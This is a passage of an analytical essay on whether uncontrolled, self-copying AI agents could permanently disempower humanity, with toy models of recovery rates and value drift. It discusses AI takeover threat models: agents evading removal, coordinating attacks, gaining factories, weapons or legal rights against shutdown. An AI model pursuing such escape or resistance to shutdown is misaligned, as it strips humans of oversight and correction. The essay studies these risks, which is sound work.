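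Ånestrand's timeline differs most from what happened in the number of agents. It had 100,000 of them in November, most trading for money and thousands attacking infrastructure. That would have been hard to overlook, and no self-sustaining population of any size is known. METR (2026) offers a likely reason. In its June progress report, agents could recreate complex programs that would take people weeks, but did significantly worse when they needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of adversaries. An agent needs these abilities to survive while people are trying to remove it. The timeline was therefore roughly right about when open-weight models could copy themselves, but too early about when they could sustain themselves.

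### Whether the agents would act as one bloc

A small population of uncontrolled agents could still matter a great deal if its members acted together. A thousand soldiers with one plan can seize a capital city that a million thieves acting separately could not. The share that uncontrolled agents would need to outweigh humans therefore depends partly on how closely they would coordinate.

Robin Hanson denies that AIs would naturally unite against people. A commenter on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay about Hanson, from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, gives the clearest version of his argument. The commenter says that clever people don't band together to defeat everyone else, though in principle they could, because they have different interests and don't see themselves as a group. AIs would likewise have different interests, and conflicts over power would probably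 not divide them from humans as a group.

If that is right, it is a mistake to treat many AIs, or even many copies of one model, as a single character with a single plan. A takeover would be hard to organise, because each agent that learned of the plan might expose it. An AI trained to catch deception in other AIs would also have no particular reason to side with the deceivers. Matthew Barnett similarly compares AIs with genetically engineered humans. He expects that such humans would largely work within existing institutions even if they were smarter than everyone else, and he expects the same of AIs.

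The point about secrecy is strong for agents that decide independently. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of exposing a plot, the plot stays secret 37% of the time, and with 700 agents, less than 0.1% of the time. But copies of one model in similar situations will tend to make the same decision, so they might all expose the plot or all keep quiet. The analogy with clever people is therefore weak for near-identical copies.

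The attack on Hugging Face fits this distinction. The agents that joined it came from the same developer and faced the same test, so cooperating helped each of them with its own task. It would be much more surprising if agents from rival companies, launched by different people to earn money for themselves, cooperated against humanity. Those agents would compete for customers and hardware, and one could gain by reporting another to the police.

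Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disputed Hanson's view in an online exchange with him. He pointed out that European powers fought each other constantly yet divided up much of the world at the expense of the people who lived there. Rival AIs could also compete fiercely and still leave humans out of any deal they reached. He thought humans might be useful allies at first, but would become a liability to any AI faction as AIs gained power.

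Responding to a related comparison with humans' domination of horses, Hanson said that horses had not built humans or put them to work in a horse society. Kokotajlo thought the advantage humans get from building and employing AIs would last only if people gave AIs suitable goals or limited their abilities. Hanson's reply is also less reassuring about agents that have already stopped working for humans. But Kokotajlo's colonial example starts from powers that could already defeat the people they colonised. It therefore supports worrying about rival AIs that are stronger than humans, but gives little reason to expect fringe agents with 0.1% of the world's chips to become that strong.

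Competing agents might also displace people without making a deal with each other. According to a reply to the comment on Carlsmith's essay, unless many AIs are robustly aligned with human interests, outcomes without a coalition could look "functionally the same for us". Farmers across Europe cleared forests for their own reasons, and many animals lost their habitat though no farmer planned it. Agents that each wanted a little more electricity, land and hardware could displace people in a similar way.

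This is a good objection to the view that a lack of coordination makes AIs safe. But it works only if the agents together take a large share of what people need, which again depends on the growth rates. A population with 0.1% of the world's computing power would barely affect the price of electricity, however selfish its members were. People who own land and power stations would also profit from selling to the agents, as long as the agents respected property. Carlsmith doubts that legal and social incentives would still protect people once AIs had most of the power to use force. If he is right, that protection would fail only after AIs had come to outweigh humans.

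Gradual displacement is easier to imagine with AI that people deploy lawfully than with agents evading human control. Lawful systems can get the newest chips without hiding, and companies, armies and governments may let them make decisions that an uncontrolled population would have to fight for the power to make.

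## What would make the loss permanent

Suppose AI agents outside human control came to outweigh humans, perhaps after lawful AI had already displaced people from most important decisions. The last step of the argument is that humans could never undo this. In this section, control means steering the long-run future, and recovery means regaining control after losing it.

A people can lose power for generations and later regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. They might still be numerous and prosperous. The paper stresses that neither very limited influence today nor a high estimated risk of permanent loss proves that the loss is irreversible. Anyone who claims it is must also explain why every later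 attempt to reverse it would fail.

### The recovery rate

Let the recovery rate be the yearly chance that humans regain long-run steering, given that they haven't done so yet. If H(t) is this rate added up over the first t years, the probability that humans still haven't recovered is

S(t) = e^(−H(t)).

If the recovery rate stays at 1% a year, its cumulative total, H, reaches 1 after a century, and humans would still not have regained control in about 37% of cases. After 500 years, that share falls below 1%. A loss of control could therefore outlast everyone who saw it happen and still be almost certain to end eventually.

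Now suppose the rate starts at 5% but halves every ten years, because each decade without recovery makes the next attempt harder. H never exceeds 0.05 × 10 / ln 2 ≈ 0.72, so humans never recover in about e^(−0.72) ≈ 49% of cases, even though their chances were five times better at the start.

| Starting rate | What happens to the rate | Unrecovered after 100 years | Never recover |
|---|---|---|---|
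| 1% a year | Stays constant | 37% | 0% |
| 5% a year | Stays constant | 0.7% | 0% |
| 5% a year | Halves every 50 years | 7% | 3% |
| 5% a year | Halves every 20 years | 25% | 24% |
| 5% a year | Halves every 10 years | 49% | 49% |
| 5% a year | Halves every 10 years, but never drops below 0.1% | 47% | 0% |

The loss is therefore permanent only if the recovery rate keeps falling towards zero. The bottom two rows look almost the same for the first century, but humans eventually recover in every case in one of them and in only about half the cases in the other. Even at a recovery rate of 0.1% a year, half of the remaining cases recover about every 700 years. To show that the loss would be permanent, one has to show that nothing would hold the rate above some small minimum, and not just that recovery would become very difficult.

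In the model, humans' chance of ever recovering control falls gradually, with no sharp "point of no return", the phrase Segerie defended. In the 49% example, the chance starts at 51%. If humans haven't recovered after ten years, it is 30%, and after thirty years it is 9%. Early attempts are worth far more than late ones.

These rates are invented, because nobody has the data to estimate real ones. The model also assumes that humans survive and that a recovery lasts. If humans had a 1% chance of regaining control each year and a 0.1% chance of going extinct, they would never regain it in about 9% of cases, even if the yearly chance of recovery never fell. And if they regained control at a rate of 1% a year but lost it again at the same rate, they would have it only about half the time in the long run.

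### What could make the rate fall

People who have left a job to machines for long enough forget how to do it. If people stopped training for a profession with a 40-year career, and its members' ages were evenly spread, half would retire within 20 years and all within 40. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which normal institutional processes can't rebuild lost human capacity because doing so would cost so much more than leaving the work to AI that no institution would find it rational. The paper doesn't specify where this threshold lies. It also warns that formal channels for objecting to AI decisions could speed up the loss, because they make further delegation look legitimate.

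Crossing this threshold wouldn't make the loss permanent. Rebuilding looks irrational only while the AI does the job acceptably, and people who were afraid of an AI system might give up a great deal to do without it. In the 2000s, the agency that maintains America's nuclear warheads found that it could no longer make a material code-named Fogbank, because most of the people who knew how had left and the records were poor. Engineers took several years to work out how to make it again. Lost skills would slow recovery, but probably wouldn't make it impossible while people still had books, schools and a reason to learn.

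Removing the agents could also become more damaging. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) describes eight ways people might permanently lose influence even if developers knew how to build powerful AIs that shut down when asked. In one, AI systems run so much of the economy that switching them off would be a catastrophe, and those who profit from the arrangement lobby to keep it. GideonF posted these scenarios for feedback, and they are not findings.

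This cause applies less directly to uncontrolled agents, because a hospital has little reason to rely on one if a lawful agent can do the same work. But both kinds of agent would share data centres and networks, so a general shutdown would do more harm with every hospital and bank that lawful AI helped to run. The harm from patching and account closures would not grow in the same way.

GideonF also compares a joint shutdown to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best if its rivals switch off their AIs and it keeps its own running. That incentive does not protect an agent that works for nobody, because no company loses its workforce when defenders remove it. Uncontrolled agents would therefore be less likely to be removed if removing them would hurt some humans' interests.

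AIs could arrange this by paying people or winning sympathy. Some people might come to regard AIs as friends, as beings with moral claims, or as worthier rulers than humans. In GideonF's account, lawmakers might then give AIs a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, along with the right to own property, vote or even hold office. GideonF concedes that people can always change a law, so legal rights alone may not be enough. These rights would be harder to withdraw if AIs could vote, or if the constitution protected them with an eternity clause, a provision that nobody may amend.

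Even with legal standing, agents that survive by hiding would have to disclose what they owned and where before a court could protect their property. Governments could then tax them, regulate them and find their machines. A population that accepted these terms might be much harder to remove but easier to keep small, and it would no longer be entirely outside human control. It would be worse for humans if lawful AIs won rights that also made it illegal to search for the uncontrolled ones.

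Material self-sufficiency would matter more than any of this. The recovery rate stays above some minimum because people have a chance to shut the agents out with new hardware. They would lose that chance if the agents had their own factories and power stations.

The remaining cause is military superiority, which would let the agents defeat people who had the skill, the will and the unity to act. Agents that owned factories but couldn't defend them would still be vulnerable. They would need only enough force to deter attacks on their own sites, not enough to conquer the world. But armies are among the institutions most likely to react early to an armed rival, so agents would probably find it easier to get weapons through an alliance with a government than to build an army in secret.

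### Disempowerment without an escape

The 2025 paper *Gradual disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, gives the best-known account of how humans could permanently lose control over the long-run future. The account doesn't involve AIs escaping. It starts from the fact that large social systems serve people partly because those systems need people to run. Companies need workers and wage-earning customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, who can strike, emigrate or revolt. Ideas spread from person to person, so a culture that ruins the people who hold it tends not to last.

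AI could end this need without any AI system seeking power. If machines did the work, fought the wars and produced most of what people read and watch, companies and governments could neglect people and still prosper. These changes could reinforce one another. For example, a company with an AI workforce could lobby for laws that suited it, and a government that drew its revenue from such companies would have less reason to listen to voters. Humans would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", as Kulveit and colleagues put it (quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026). They argue that making each AI do what its designers intend would not prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

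Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that he thinks democracy spread because of competition between states rather than moral enlightenment. In his account, states that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. He said there is a limit to how bad life can get for people while they are needed.

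If Duvenaud is right, people who were no longer needed would also lose their best means of recovery. Workers can't win concessions by striking if their employer doesn't need them. Countries funded by oil instead of taxes offer some support for this, since many of their governments are not very accountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception, a strong democracy with a great deal of oil. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can last for decades after a government's need for its citizens' taxes has weakened, though Norway still needs its people for almost everything else.

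Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is one of the more detailed criticisms of the idea. He agrees that culture becomes more dangerous once it no longer has to keep people productive. But he thinks the most convincing scenarios either rely on misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what the people it works for want, or end with power concentrated among a few humans. He treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at those two risks rather than as an important separate risk. A commenter on the announcement of *Gradual disempowerment* also thought power was more likely to go to a few humans, or to plainly misaligned AIs, than that all humans would lose it.

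The critics reasonably point out that someone would still own the companies, and that owners with honest and capable AI advisers should notice they were losing power and do something about it. Rule by a few owners could be terrible for everyone else, but some humans would still be in control and could later choose to share power.

Ownership might become a formality. Britain's tax agency still collects money in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend it. This example supports the claim that people can keep formal power after losing real control, but not the claim that the loss would happen quietly. English kings noticed that they were losing power, and Charles I fought a civil war to keep his before Parliament's side beheaded him.

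*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection to gradual scenarios, which is that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a lot to assume of a society in which most people are losing their income and influence. A depression, a war or a political backlash could interrupt that progress, and each interruption would give people a chance to regain some control.

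### What an uncontrolled population would add

An AI population outside human control could make gradual disempowerment harder to reverse, though gradual disempowerment can happen without one. GideonF does not count a world of automated companies as permanently disempowered as long as humans could still coordinate to switch the AIs off, even if they never did. Agents that nobody can switch off would remove part of that option.

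Uncontrolled agents would also make it riskier for people to use whatever control they had left. By this stage people would probably rely on lawful AI to defend them, so switching it off would leave them disarmed and the uncontrolled agents with less competition. A government that wanted to take decisions back from its own AI systems might therefore delay doing so year after year, for good reasons each time. A fairly small uncontrolled population could have this effect if it was dangerous enough to require constant defence.

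Davidson's objection is also weaker in this mixed case. He doubts that people would lose power to AIs that do what their owners want, but uncontrolled agents have no owner who can direct them. How much this matters depends on the agents' share of the world's resources, since people would still have honest advisers and loyal, lawful AI.

An uncontrolled population could also have the opposite effect. A visible enemy might keep governments cooperating, as in the Rogue Replication Timeline, and make people more careful about handing decisions to machines. An ordinary gradual decline in human control would give them no clear signal of when to act. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

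### Lock-in and path-dependence

*AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make institutions last indefinitely. It defines a feature of the world as becoming locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change over time. For example, a world could be locked into a cycle of booms and busts.

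The philosopher William MacAskill adopts this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) but prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", because no clear line separates lock-in from weaker effects. The term covers effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. MacAskill disputes the view that all effects of our actions except extinction fade over time. He argues that history has been changeable because rulers die, can't choose their successors' values, and face inventions and rivals they didn't foresee, and that advanced technology could remove each of these causes.

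The clearest example, which MacAskill takes from *AGI and Lock-In*, is a world power that wants its constitution to last forever. It builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, gives it command of military and police robots, and stores copies in many places so that no single disaster can destroy it. It also reloads the original from time to time to check that the AGIs now in charge haven't drifted from their purpose. Human regimes can't make this check, because they can't ask dead founders what they meant.

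MacAskill also thinks that a short period in power could be enough to start the process. A world government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If such governments had a 90% chance of surviving each period, about 35% of them would still be in power after ten periods, which is more than 10,000 years. But all of them would eventually fall if the risk stayed the same, so to last forever, a government would also need its chance of falling in each period to keep shrinking.

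Writers who take lock-in seriously have doubts about it. Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century for humanity. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Nobody has seen an institution last even 10,000 years, so the argument rests entirely on what the technology might allow.

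An uncontrolled AI population seems unlikely to produce this kind of lock-in. *What is lock-in?*, a collection of definitions, includes an earlier one by Riedel that requires a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order, with values that don't change. A population of competing agents has no single decision-maker. It couldn't agree on a constitution, let alone enforce one, and any agent that fixed its behaviour forever could lose out to others that kept adapting. MacAskill himself lists competition among the reasons societies change.

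But the definition in *AGI and Lock-In* allows for a future in which the agents could keep competing and changing without end, and the only thing that stays fixed is that humans have no say in where the world is going. Human history is a loose parallel. Empires, religions and technologies have come and gone for thousands of years without chimpanzees ever gaining control.

Humans could be excluded from control without anyone enforcing the exclusion. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales examines what would have to be true for powerful AI to disempower people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* summarises three mechanisms he discusses: domination, in which AIs exercise power over humans; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which AIs play the key role in determining humanity's future. Domination is hard to imagine without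 some coordination, but disenfranchisement could happen simply because the agents held most of the resources and ignored people.

MacAskill also writes that power could persist without a single ruler if defence became much easier than attack. Whoever held a territory at that point could keep it, even against stronger rivals. If AI agents already had their own factories and power stations, the division of the world between agents and humans might last as long as defence kept its advantage. That advantage would also protect human territory, so humans would lose the power to direct the world as a whole but might keep a secure part of it.

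Such a world might not be an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His definition includes extinction, as well as a collapse or an oppressive regime from which humanity can't recover. By this definition, 500 years in which humans couldn't steer the long-run future would not be an existential catastrophe if they then recovered and could still achieve most of what they could have achieved before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly requires a loss extensive and permanent enough to curtail humanity's future potential. It adds that this assessment involves value judgments, such as which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

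### Ways back

The loss of human control would be permanent only if every route to recovery failed. If four independent routes each had a 0.5% chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance of recovery would be about 2% a year. If three of them then closed for good, the fourth would still have a 50% chance of succeeding within about 139 years. This is a strong reason to doubt claims that the loss would be permanent, though it is weaker if the same event could close several routes at once.

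People might regain control if the agents fought one another over hardware. The agents might offer people a deal, or weaken one another until people could remove them. But an alliance with a much stronger partner can defeat a common enemy without giving the weaker side control. The Tlaxcalans of central Mexico, for example, joined the Spanish in 1519 to defeat their old enemies, the Aztecs. They won the war and gained some privileges, but then lived under Spanish rule for three centuries.

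People would have better odds of regaining control if the AI population depended on human supply chains, because they could replace the hardware gradually without having to win a single decisive battle. The hard part would be getting enough manufacturers and governments to take part, but even slow and quarrelsome institutions might manage that with time.

Aligned AI could help with several routes at once. It could hunt for uncontrolled agents, teach people skills they had lost, and warn governments which arrangements would leave them powerless. It could also help rivals negotiate, although GideonF points out that AI negotiators might bring fixed attitudes to risk and bargaining, and that some parties would gain by sabotaging the talks. If aligned AI did most of the work of defeating the uncontrolled population, humans would recover long-run steering only if the AI then left the important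 decisions to them. Otherwise friendly agents would have replaced hostile ones, which might be a great improvement but would not be a recovery in the sense used here.

Many groups have regained power after losses that could have seemed permanent at the time. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the last of Poland in 1795, and it became independent again in 1918, after 123 years. If lost power had a constant 1% chance of being recovered each year, 29% of recoveries would take at least that long. India regained its independence after nearly two centuries of British domination, and black South Africans won the vote in national elections in 1994.

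These reversals had causes that might not apply to AI agents. Poland regained independence after all three empires that had ruled it collapsed in or just after the First World War. South Africa's mines and factories depended on black workers, who could strike. In every case the rulers were human, so they aged, changed their minds, and had no lasting advantage in intelligence over the people they ruled. Agents that could copy themselves, preserve their goals and do without human labour would lack most of these weaknesses, though they could still ruin one another in a war.

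People whose conquerors wanted their land more than their labour have usually fared worse. In Australia, British settlers took most of the continent and brought in their own workforce, and Aboriginal resistance did not drive them out. Aboriginal Australians have not regained control of the continent. They have regained some land and legal rights, largely through the courts and parliaments of the society that displaced them.

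## The argument that humans never controlled the future

The British settlers who took over Australia didn't choose what it would be like two centuries later. The First Fleet went there to set up a prison colony, and Australia is now a rich country whose people mostly live in cities. Some writers think every generation is in this position. If they are right, an uncontrolled AI population couldn't end human control over the long-run future, because humans have never had it.

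The argument runs as follows.

1. No generation has chosen what the world would be like centuries later.
2. The biggest changes came from competition between groups and from drift, meaning changes in values and customs that nobody planned.
3. Humans have therefore never had long-run steering.
4. An AI population can't take away something that humans never had.

In this argument, "control" means only steering the long-run future. People have often been able to stop or direct particular machines, and losing that ability could do a lot of harm, whatever happens centuries later.

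### Farming, constitutions and the ozone layer

The rise of farming is probably the best evidence for the argument. Farming feeds more people per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming, or die. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably have refused the change if they had been given the choice. Jared Diamond called adopting farming the worst mistake in human history. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Assadi, 2025) replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. The paper calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

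Assadi also gives examples of choices that lasted. Countries agreed to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make these countries less competitive. Some constitutions and religions have for centuries kept features that don't obviously help a society compete.

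These examples show that people can influence the distant future, but not that they can choose it. The American constitution, written in 1787, created a Senate and a presidency that still exist. But most of the men who wrote it disliked political parties, which soon came to dominate both institutions.

Assadi suspects that even this much influence may be temporary. Most people now have far more than they need to survive, so their societies can keep customs that use up resources. If economic growth ended and population caught up, they would have less to spare. Technology has also changed too fast recently for competition to eliminate every practice that does badly. If progress slowed, competition would have more time to do this.

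### Hanson's version

Robin Hanson made a version of this argument in April 2023. He assumes that human cultures can take very different forms, and that they have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. A thousand years of change at today's pace would then take less than 20 years. Even if nobody built another AI, people would live alongside more powerful descendants whose values they found very strange.

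Hanson thinks many people want more control over AI than anyone has ever had over their descendants. They want AI to do what they would have wanted, forever, even when they aren't around and even where they couldn't say what they wanted.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Robin Hanson discusses the fear that endless change will eventually take civilisation somewhere people don't want to be. He accepts that people may just have been lucky so far, and says it may even be worth considering a central power that could block changes worldwide, but he doesn't think AI is the fundamental problem. He also thinks humans might live comfortably and still lose their place at the centre of civilisation, as AIs gradually grow richer under the same rules that now decide which people run things.

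Hanson's reasons for staying calm don't apply well to uncontrolled agents. He expects most AIs to come from companies that test them closely, compete for customers and pay for any damage. Nobody tests an uncontrolled population or pays for the damage it does. Hanson could still be right that humans never controlled the future, but there is much less reason to expect a good result from uncontrolled agents than from the AIs he describes.

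He added a more personal argument in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), which describes AIs as our descendants rather than as competing aliens. He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, which for at least the last 10,000 years has mostly been culture. Developers are now giving AIs tendencies to value friendship, art, law and much else in human culture, and he expects AIs to pass these on when they help build their successors. He compares fear of AI to a rule that nobody may leave Earth because people in space would one day outnumber those who stayed, even though the people in space would be our descendants too.

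Hanson supports this by arguing that natural selection favours instincts for helping one's descendants, even very different ones. That may explain the instincts, but it doesn't give people a reason to welcome whatever descends from them. His account of inheritance also fits some AIs better than others. A model trained on human writing picks up a lot of human culture. But after hundreds of generations in which copies survived by hiding or earning money, its descendants might keep only the parts of that culture that helped them do so.

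Hanson himself doesn't treat the absence of control as good. In the later *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), he worries that the rapid changes in our cultural norms come mostly from cultural evolution rather than from reason.

### Technology without a designer

The engineer Edward Lee came to a similar conclusion from 40 years of writing software. In *Are We Losing Control?*, Lee (2021) rejects what he calls "digital creationism", the idea that every feature of a technology results from someone's deliberate decision. He thinks engineers are closer to agents of mutation in a Darwinian process. The programs, libraries and tools they already have shape the result more than their own decisions do, and the culture around a product strongly affects whether it succeeds.

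Lee borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain about fishing boats in Brittany. Boatbuilders copied existing boats, and a very bad boat sank before anyone could copy it, so good designs could spread even if no builder understood what made them good.

Lee concludes, "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." But he then says that people can nudge the process, and that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. These claims don't fit together well, because if people can redirect the process, they have some influence over where it goes, which they could lose.

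His essay belongs to an old debate about technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. In the early 1960s, the philosopher Jacques Ellul believed that technology was on a fixed path towards less human freedom. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in the 1970s that people build tools to serve their goals but often end up changing their goals to suit the tools. Kevin Kelly later described technology as a whole as something like an evolving organism.

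Zimmerman (2026), a technology investor, defends human choice in a review of this debate in Palladium Magazine. He repeats the biologist Jerry Coyne's objection to Kelly that real evolution depends on chance and is not deterministic. He also argues that people who dislike a technology can always build a new one.

Neither point gives much reason to think that humans control the future. If the future depends on chance, humans control it no more than if it were inevitable. An inventor can always build an alternative to a technology, but that won't make a rival army give up the original.

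The political scientist Allan Dafoe has a more convincing account. He thinks both sides of the debate can be right, depending mainly on the scale they consider. A single community may have a lot of freedom to choose its technology, but on a larger scale military and economic competition limits that freedom, because societies that refuse a useful technology may lose out to those that adopt it.

Japan's rulers made a choice with lasting effects, but outside pressure eventually overturned it. They tightly restricted foreign trade and travel for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and put an end to the policy. Within a few decades, Japan had railways and a modern navy.

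Dafoe's account explains how people can make every technology and still not choose the overall direction of technological development. It also suggests that agreements between competitors to hold back could change this, and such agreements are sometimes possible, as with CFCs. An uncontrolled AI population would be another competitor, and nobody could sign an agreement on its behalf.

### Control as a feedback loop

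Some of this disagreement is about what counts as control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a July 2026 paper by Ze Shen Chin and colleagues, defines it as the ability to set goals that one can plausibly reach and to reach them reliably. The goal also can't be something that is certain to happen anyway, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as controlling the sunrise.

Reaching a goal in a changing world takes a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do about it, and acting. Each new round starts by sensing what the last action changed. A thermostat does this for room temperature, and a government does it far more slowly, using statistics, debates and laws.

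A controller also needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to counter, a condition the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby called requisite variety. Suppose 12 things can go wrong, and any given response leads to a different outcome in each of the 12 cases. A controller with three responses can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 12/3 = 4. To get the same good outcome every time, it needs 12 responses.

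Having enough possible responses may not help a controller that reacts too slowly, can't reach the right place, or faces too many small problems at once. AI can cause all of these difficulties without taking control of anything. The paper's examples include courts overwhelmed with fake evidence, and people who rely on AI for so long that their own decision-making gets worse. The paper concludes that humans can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence, and that such losses have been possible for a long time. In the Netherlands, for example, AI wrongly flagged people applying for benefits as fraudsters.

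By this definition, humanity has never been close to controlling the long-run future. Nobody sets goals for all of humanity, and the people who adopt a policy don't live to see its effects 300 years later.

But the loop doesn't have to fit within one generation. People can notice their predecessors' mistakes and change course, or even change the goal. Chin and colleagues allow that a loose group, such as a community of researchers in many countries, can set and reach goals without a central authority. Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. They didn't choose the whole future, but they kept a serious mistake from continuing.

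Some social theorists would still refuse to call this control. The paper cites Watson and Brezovec, who argue that outsiders can only disturb a social system, not command it. Chin and colleagues answer that if someone can see how a system reacts and reliably get it to go where they want, they control it, though imperfectly. This is close to what Lee calls nudging. The paper therefore treats control as a matter of degree and always examines who has it and at what level.

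### How much there would be to lose

Humans don't fully control the long-run future, but it doesn't follow that an AI population outside their control would take nothing away from them. A farmer doesn't fully control his harvest, because weather and pests can ruin it, but if he lost the farm he would still lose most of his influence over what grows there.

A toy model makes the disagreement clearer. If each generation passes on a fraction k of the values it received, a fraction kⁿ of the original values remains after n generations. The rates in the table are invented, since nobody knows how to measure k.

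| Passed on by each generation | Left after 5 generations | Left after 20 generations | Left after 100 generations | Half gone after about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 69 generations |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 generations |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 generations |
| 80% | 33% | 1% | Almost nothing | 3 generations |

Twenty generations take about 500 years. Suppose an AI population would lower the share of values each generation passes on to 80%, so that only 1% of today's values remained by then. If people would otherwise have passed on 99% per generation, the AI population would reduce what remained from 82% to 1%. If they would have passed on 90%, it would reduce what remained from 12% to 1%, a much smaller loss. In this model's terms, Hanson thinks the rate is already fairly low and that change will soon speed up anyway. At fifty times today's pace, 20 generations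 of drift would take ten years.

Over very long periods, the model supports Hanson's argument even more strongly. After 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, almost nothing is left at either 90% or 80%, so the AI population would have made hardly any difference.

But it can't be right that people lose all their values equally easily. Parents in very different societies have loved their children, and people generally dislike pain and enjoy company, mostly for biological reasons. Suppose that 30% of people's values never fade, while each generation passes on 90% of the rest. The fraction left after 20 generations is then

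0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 39%,

and it never falls below 30%. If AIs without human biology came to outweigh humans, the world might stop reflecting even that 30%. With this change, the model implies that an AI population would still matter after 2,500 years, when ordinary drift would have removed nearly everything else.

So the dispute is partly about how fast human values change, and partly about whether AIs would keep the values that people have never lost. Historians and anthropologists might make some progress on the first question by comparing societies over time. The second question depends on what kind of AIs people build and what happens to the ones that escape.

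### Replies to Hanson, and his answers

Many people fear AI more than their own descendants because they think descendants would at least be human. Cultures have changed enormously, but the people in them have always needed food, sleep and each other. Hanson found that most people who responded to his argument assumed something like this, and complained that they couldn't explain much about why.

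He thinks developers will make AIs think and act roughly as people do, so that they fit into jobs and social roles designed for humans. He also thinks that fear of punishment and disapproval, more than kindness, is what usually keeps people from robbing or killing each other, and that AIs could have the same reasons to behave.

Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, thinks Hanson infers too quickly that AIs will have values similar to humans' from the claim that developers will train them to fit into the human economy. An AI could do an accountant's job very well without caring about anything an accountant cares about. Punishment is also a poor safeguard against an uncontrolled population, since people can't punish agents they can't find or stop.

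It also matters that earlier generations could correct some of their mistakes. Hanson is wary of this ability because he thinks that if people had understood the changes ahead of them, they would have voted against most of them, including many that turned out well. His example is nuclear energy, a future he says the public saw unusually clearly 50 years ago and in effect voted against.

Hanson reasonably notes that people can stop things that weren't mistakes. But if voters held back a major technology for half a century, people have had a lot of influence over the future, whether or not they used it well. His example counts against the claim that an AI population would have no human control to take away.

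Carlsmith is more interested in Hanson's other claim, that future humans will be very different from us. He argues that if human values would drift so far, even without AI, that our descendants would create a world we would consider worthless, then anyone who cares whether the future is good has a reason to want more control over it. Hanson's evidence would mean that AI is less of a special case and that the general problem of value drift is worse.

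Hanson asks whether we're glad the ancient Greeks didn't try to make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that this is a bad test, because almost anyone is glad to have their own values. If we created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad we hadn't stopped them.

Carlsmith would rather ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after thinking it over. Aristotle defended slavery, but if good arguments could have convinced him that it was wrong, then preventing later people from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards. The toy model would still count abolition as a loss of his values, so keeping one's values is different from having a good influence on the future.

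Hanson can't really give this answer, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed. He seems left with the view that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after careful reflection, and that we should still follow their example and not try to control the values of future people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson may be overestimating how horrified they would be.

Carlsmith gives a good reply to the view that people shouldn't mind losing influence because they never had full control. But he doesn't refute the historical claim that they never had it, since a strong reason to want control over the future doesn't show that anyone has it or could get it.

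### Losing a chance of control

AI might instead let humans choose their long-run future for the first time. Assadi points out that for most of history, people lacked the technology to coordinate across the world, so their failure to do so is limited evidence about whether they could later. AI could preserve complex values far better than books can, enforce rules, and help rivals negotiate. A reliable lie detector, if anyone could build one, would let leaders show that they meant what they said.

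Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or an advantage for defence over attack so large that each society could ignore its competitors. Suppose a world government has a 50% chance, cooperation has a 50% chance if there is no world government, and a strong defensive advantage has a 50% chance if there is neither. The probability that none of them happens is then 0.5³ = 12.5%. To lower that to 1%, each of the three chances would have to be about 78%.

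Assadi doesn't offer an estimate of his own. Having one of the three would only make it possible for humanity to choose its future. People would still need to know a great deal about the consequences of their choices.

An uncontrolled AI population could make all three less useful. A world government couldn't enforce a ban on agents it had no way to stop. An agreement between countries wouldn't restrain agents that no country directs. A strong defence would keep out invaders, but many of the agents would already be running on machines inside the country.

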